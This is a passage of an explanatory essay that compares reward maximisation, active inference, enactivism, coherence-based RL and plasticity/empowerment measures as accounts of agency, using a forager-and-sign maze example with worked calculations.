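### The same route from reward

A forager that maximises reward will also read the sign if it plans with its beliefs. Suppose food brings a reward of 1 and everything else brings 0, and let b be the forager's probability that the food is on the left. With one move left, its expected reward is the larger of b and 1 − b. At the junction b is 0.5, so entering an arm at once brings 0.5 units of food on average. After reading the sign, b is either 1 or 0, so the forager can expect 1 unit. Reading the sign therefore adds 0.5 units to the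 food it can expect, although reading brings no reward itself. If the sign were right only 80% of the time, reading it would add 0.3.

*Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* (2021) contrasts an agent that reads the sign with a "purely goal directed agent" that heads straight for an arm. The contrast holds only if the goal-directed agent ignores what it will learn. *Knowledge is reward* (2021) describes a learner whose state includes its belief about where the reward is. Trained on reward, the learner came to visit the cue and then collect the reward in most runs.

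Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, explains why the two approaches so often agree. Expected free energy, with risk measured over observations, can be rearranged as

expected free energy = −(average log preference) − (information gained)

For the sign this is 2.32 − 1 = 1.32, as before. Standard active inference plans a fixed sequence of moves, as if the agent could not revise it on the way. A reward maximiser that planned like that would assign no value to the sign. Wei proves that the information term makes up for some of what such a planner loses. Similarly, the reward for variety that Singh and colleagues gave their simulated bird helped make up for its inability to remember where it had looked.

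The approaches lead to different behaviour when information is useless. Suppose the forager has one move remaining and knows that the food is on the left. Beside the sign is a covered board with one of eight pictures on it, all equally likely and none related to food. The forager's preferences are 0.3 for food, 0.075 for each picture and 0.1 spread over everything else. Entering the left arm scores log₂(1/0.3) = 1.74 bits, where lower is better. Looking at the picture scores 3.74 bits minus the 3 bits of information it brings, which is 0.74. The forager therefore looks at the picture and doesn't eat, whereas one that maximised the log preferences as rewards would eat. Wei warns that the information term can leave an agent "distracted" from its task in this way.

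The board can distract the forager only once, because the forager has nothing left to learn after seeing the picture. A screen of static would not hold its attention, though it held the attention of the robot rewarded for prediction errors. Static is unpredictable even to an agent that knows the state of the screen, so it counts as ambiguity and brings no information. In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) subtract a further term for *novelty*, which is information about lasting features of the world. With this term, the forager might visit an unfamiliar sign partly to find out how reliable it is.

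Wilson and colleagues suggest that agents should seek information only about things they have preferences over. A forager like that would ignore the board, but it would also be much harder to tell apart from a reward maximiser.

### Preferences that fit any behaviour

*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents active inference as a way to think about agency "beyond reward maximisation". Wilson and colleagues likewise stress that an agent's preferences are log-probabilities, not rewards. But these preferences are easy to convert into rewards. If we take the logarithms of the forager's original preferences and add 3.32 to each, we get rewards of 2.32 for food, 1 for a reading and 0 for an empty arm. Nuijten and colleagues themselves describe a preference distribution as proportional to an exponentiated reward. Wei converts the information term as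 well, by treating expected free energy as a reward that depends on the agent's beliefs. An RL researcher can therefore describe the active-inference forager as a reward maximiser by giving it an internal reward for information.

Conversely, Da Costa and colleagues state that any RL agent that meets their assumptions behaves like an active-inference agent "under some implicit prediction and preference models". For the pacing robot, we can set a preference of 0.99 for having just crossed and 0.01 for having just stayed. Crossing then gives about 0.01 bits of surprise and staying gives 6.6, so a robot that minimises surprise paces. We chose these numbers after watching the robot, as we did the reward of 1 for each crossing.

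If a forager ignored the sign, we could say that it disliked reading signs or that it believed this one was broken. Wilson and colleagues more or less endorse this procedure. They write that when an active-inference agent behaves unexpectedly, the cause is its beliefs, preferences or model of the world, and never its decision rule, which always minimises expected free energy. A modeller who can adjust all three can explain any behaviour, as with Armstrong and Mindermann's planners.

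Active inference makes a risky prediction if the modeller fixes the preferences beforehand. One bit of information should then make up for halving a preference, whether or not the information is useful. RL researchers who add a curiosity bonus have to choose its weight β, but in active inference the formula sets the weight. We could estimate a forager's preferences from choices that teach it nothing, then uncover the board and see whether it gives up as much as predicted in order to look. The prediction is no longer risky if we can sharpen or flatten all the preferences afterwards to fit the result, because that changes the relative weight of information just as adjusting β would.

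As a theory of agency, active inference identifies the forager's goal with its preferences and attributes its actions to expected free energy. The second claim can shift in meaning in the same ways as "it maximises reward". Da Costa and colleagues describe behaviour and set aside what the agent represents, while Wilson and colleagues treat preferences as desires that cause actions. Neither account explains why the forager's preferences are the right ones for it. Someone must also separate the agent from its environment before the calculation starts. López-Díaz and Gershenson object that free-energy descriptions can't be used to identify which systems are agents, since they may fit pendulums and power grids as well as organisms.

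### Why food matters to the forager

Enactive accounts of the mind try to explain where preferences come from. They hold that an organism perceives by acting, and that its surroundings have meaning for it because of what it is and what it does. Enactivists call this *sense-making*. Food matters to the forager because its body runs down without it. This is the same standard that the organisational account found in self-producing cells. The sign matters because the forager can walk up to it, see it and use it. Some things attract the forager and others repel it, and we need not assume that it maximises any quantity.

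Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, argue that theories of intelligence usually start too late. When we described the maze, we had already separated the forager from its surroundings, made food the goal and picked out one patch of colour as a sign. A newborn forager would have to arrive at all of this. Weinbaum and Veitas think that intelligence begins with forming a problem and that goals and boundaries emerge gradually. This is a fair criticism of how we described the maze, but they admit that their alternative concept "can never be spoken of clearly".

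Richard Sutton, who formulated the reward hypothesis, makes a more concrete proposal with Rafiee in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026). They want AI researchers to adopt four enactive ideas: continual experience, the inseparability of action and perception, autonomy, and embodiment. They think RL already does this in part. A simple controller, such as a thermostat, measures only its current distance from its target, so a controller that steered towards food would have no reason to walk away from both arms to read the sign. An RL agent judges its behaviour by the eventual results, so it can learn that reading it was worthwhile. But its standard of success still comes from outside, through the reward function. Rafiee and Sutton see internal rewards and active inference as steps towards giving the agent its own standard, and conclude that nobody has yet built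 a machine whose standards come from its own organisation.

They could explain what draws the forager to the sign with an idea they take from the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. He thought we constantly adjust our bodies to get a better grip on a situation, as when we tilt our heads to make out a sound. A felt tension guides these movements, without explicit reasoning. On this view, the forager should approach an unclear sign before working out whether reading it is worthwhile.

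Rafiee and Sutton also expect agents that learn by acting to cope better when a familiar pattern breaks. They borrow the example of a system that has learned from recordings that traffic lights go from green to yellow to red. It can continue the sequence, but it has no other knowledge to use when the light fails. Similarly, a forager that had only watched others obey the sign might be helpless if the sign jammed halfway between left and right. One that had learned by moving around might push the sign or look at it from another side.

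If experiments confirmed this, they would show that an agent learns things by acting that it doesn't learn by watching. They would not favour sense-making over reward, because an RL agent also learns by acting. To separate the two, we need a case where something matters to an organism because it affects the organism's ability to maintain itself, and no reward theory predicts that it matters. Hunger is not such a case, because Keramati and Gutkin's theory already derives reward from bodily need. Saccharin is awkward for the enactive account, since animals work for it although it does nothing to sustain them. An enactivist can reply that sweetness matters because it usually comes with energy, but then what matters to the animal no longer depends only on what the animal is and does now.

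López-Díaz and Gershenson, who are sympathetic to enactivism, complain that it often fails to specify what kind of internal organisation lets a system act in anticipation. The forager's detour is an anticipatory action. Hunger explains why food matters to the forager, but not how it comes to walk away from both places where food might be. Rafiee and Sutton concede that they have not made their concepts testable. They ask, for instance, whether self-maintenance in a machine would mean preserving its battery charge, its hardware or its learned skills, and whether a program with access to software tools has a body.

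The enactive account is most useful for explaining where an agent's standards come from, and through them, what its goals are. It also treats the boundary between agent and environment as something the organism produces. Its description of what moves the forager towards the sign is suggestive, but it doesn't yet provide a mechanism.

### Coherence

Suppose the forager has a poor memory and would forget what it read on the sign before getting back to the junction. It could pick up a twig at the sign and carry it on the side where the food is. *Cohering Reinforcement Learning* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup, 2026) discusses actions like this, which rearrange the world so that the agent can act well in it. One of its examples is that even expert Tetris players rotate falling pieces on the screen when they could rotate them in their heads.

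They argue that an agent needs such actions when its present state leaves out something relevant to what comes next. The junction alone looks the same to the forager whether the food is on the left or the right. By using the twig, the forager gives itself a state in which what it can see and feel at the junction is enough to choose correctly.

Harutyunyan and colleagues believe that a separate principle, *coherence*, drives this behaviour. They describe it as a "resonant coupling" between the agent and its environment. They accept that carrying the twig should eventually increase reward, but deny that this is why the forager carries it. They point out that an ordinary RL agent would struggle to learn the trick, because it gets the food much later and has trouble tracing its success back to the twig.

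This is a good reason to think that a reward for food may not be enough in practice. It is a weaker reason to think that what is missing isn't a reward, because an internal reward helped Singh and colleagues' bird, which had a similar limitation. Harutyunyan and colleagues anticipate the suggestion of adding a reward, and reply that treating coherence as one would only add another quantity to trade off. They propose changing the kind of number RL uses.

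RL programs often estimate the value of an action by multiplying *features*, which describe how the environment appears, by *weights*, which represent what the agent values. Harutyunyan and colleagues make both of them complex numbers, so that each has an angle as well as a size. For a feature φ and a weight w, the product is

w\*φ = |w| |φ| (cos θ + i sin θ)

where θ is the difference between their angles and w\* is w with its angle reversed. If the angles match, θ is 0 and the whole product is ordinary, real value. If they don't, some of it becomes imaginary. Harutyunyan and colleagues call this part *epistemic torque* and interpret it as the agent's confusion.

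If both sizes are 1 and the angles differ by 60 degrees when the forager arrives at the junction, the real part is 0.5 and the imaginary part is 0.87. If reading the sign makes the angles equal, the real part rises to 1 and the imaginary part falls to 0. These real values match the food the forager can expect before and after reading the sign, but only because we picked 60 degrees. Harutyunyan and colleagues have no rule yet for calculating the angle from what an agent sees or believes, and they leave the algorithms for later work. Until they have one, we can choose angles to fit whatever the forager does.

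It is also unclear whether the proposal avoids maximisation. On their account, the agent still wants more real value, and aligning the angles is a way to get it. A forager that chose the action with the largest real part would still be maximising a number, even if that number partly measured how well the forager fitted its surroundings. They note that complex numbers have no natural order, so an instruction to take the largest one needs rethinking, but they haven't said what should replace it.

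They do distinguish coherence from merely avoiding surprise. An agent that only avoids surprise could sit in a dark room where nothing happens, while a coherent agent gains value by resolving confusion, so it has a reason to go and find some. That is a fair objection to the first agent, but our active-inference forager also prefers food and seeks information, so it has two reasons to leave the room.

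Coherence is one answer to the question of what moves an agent, and it also bears on where the agent's boundary lies. The features are supposed to be outside the agent and the weights inside, but Harutyunyan and colleagues let the modeller choose what counts as a feature and what counts as a weight, and the twig can serve the same function as a memory. They leave reward to define the forager's goal and the standard by which finding food counts as success.

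### Influence without a goal

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, describe agents without mentioning what they want. They use empowerment, the influence of an agent's actions on what it observes, as a measure of the agent and not as an internal reward. *Plasticity* measures influence in the other direction, from observations to actions. In its simplest form, for one agent in one environment, it is a sum over time steps:

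plasticity = Σ I(observations so far ; next action | earlier actions)

where I is the number of bits that the observations provide about the next action. For a forager that always reads the sign and obeys it, the reading settles whether it turns left or right, so its plasticity is 1 bit. A forager that went left whatever it saw would have a plasticity of 0.

Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's plasticity equals the empowerment of its environment, since both measure how much the environment influences the agent. They also prove that an agent can't maximise its plasticity and its empowerment over the same period. To illustrate this, they imagine a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the room at one end, the light switches at random and the lever does nothing, so the mouse can learn from the light but can't control it. In the room at the other end, the lever controls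 the light completely, so the mouse learns nothing new by watching it. The rooms in between allow some learning and some control.

Wilson and colleagues calculate empowerment for their version of the maze. At the junction it is 1 bit, because the agent expects the same mixture of outcomes from either arm and so can distinguish only two options, an arm or the sign. In an arm it falls to 0, because nothing the agent does there makes any difference. After the agent reads the sign, its three moves lead to three different observations, so its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. This gives some support to their claim that exploring increases an agent's control.

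Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if both quantities are above zero. This would exclude the hard-wired corridor robot, whose motor turns the same way whatever happens, but include a thermostat, which both responds to the temperature and changes it.

The test also depends on which alternatives we consider. If food were always on the left and the sign always showed this, even the obedient forager would have a plasticity of 0, because its observations could not have been different. Abel and colleagues show that this holds in every deterministic environment, and they allow for it by measuring plasticity over a range of environments. Empowerment raises a similar problem. Wilson and colleagues point out that an agent that always visits the sign and then the cheese has no empowerment if we count only what it actually does. We have to count what it could have done,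 which means deciding which possibilities to include. The measures also take the boundary between the agent and its environment as given, so whether something passes the test can depend on the modeller's choices.

Plasticity and empowerment also don't distinguish success from failure. A forager that read the sign and always went to the other arm would starve, but its plasticity would still be 1 bit, and its empowerment at each point would match that of the forager that eats. Hadi, reporting on a seminar series that covered the framework, noticed that it has "no reason to do one thing rather than another". Shenhav, the next speaker in the series, proposed to fill this gap with anticipated feeling.

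Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, make plasticity an agent's only reward, which it collects at each step and tries to maximise. They tested the agent in a small world with two rooms, one where its moves worked reliably and one where every move took it to a random square. The agent headed for the random room, where there was always something new to react to. A forager built this way would prefer a sign that flashed left and right at random forever to one that showed it where the food was.
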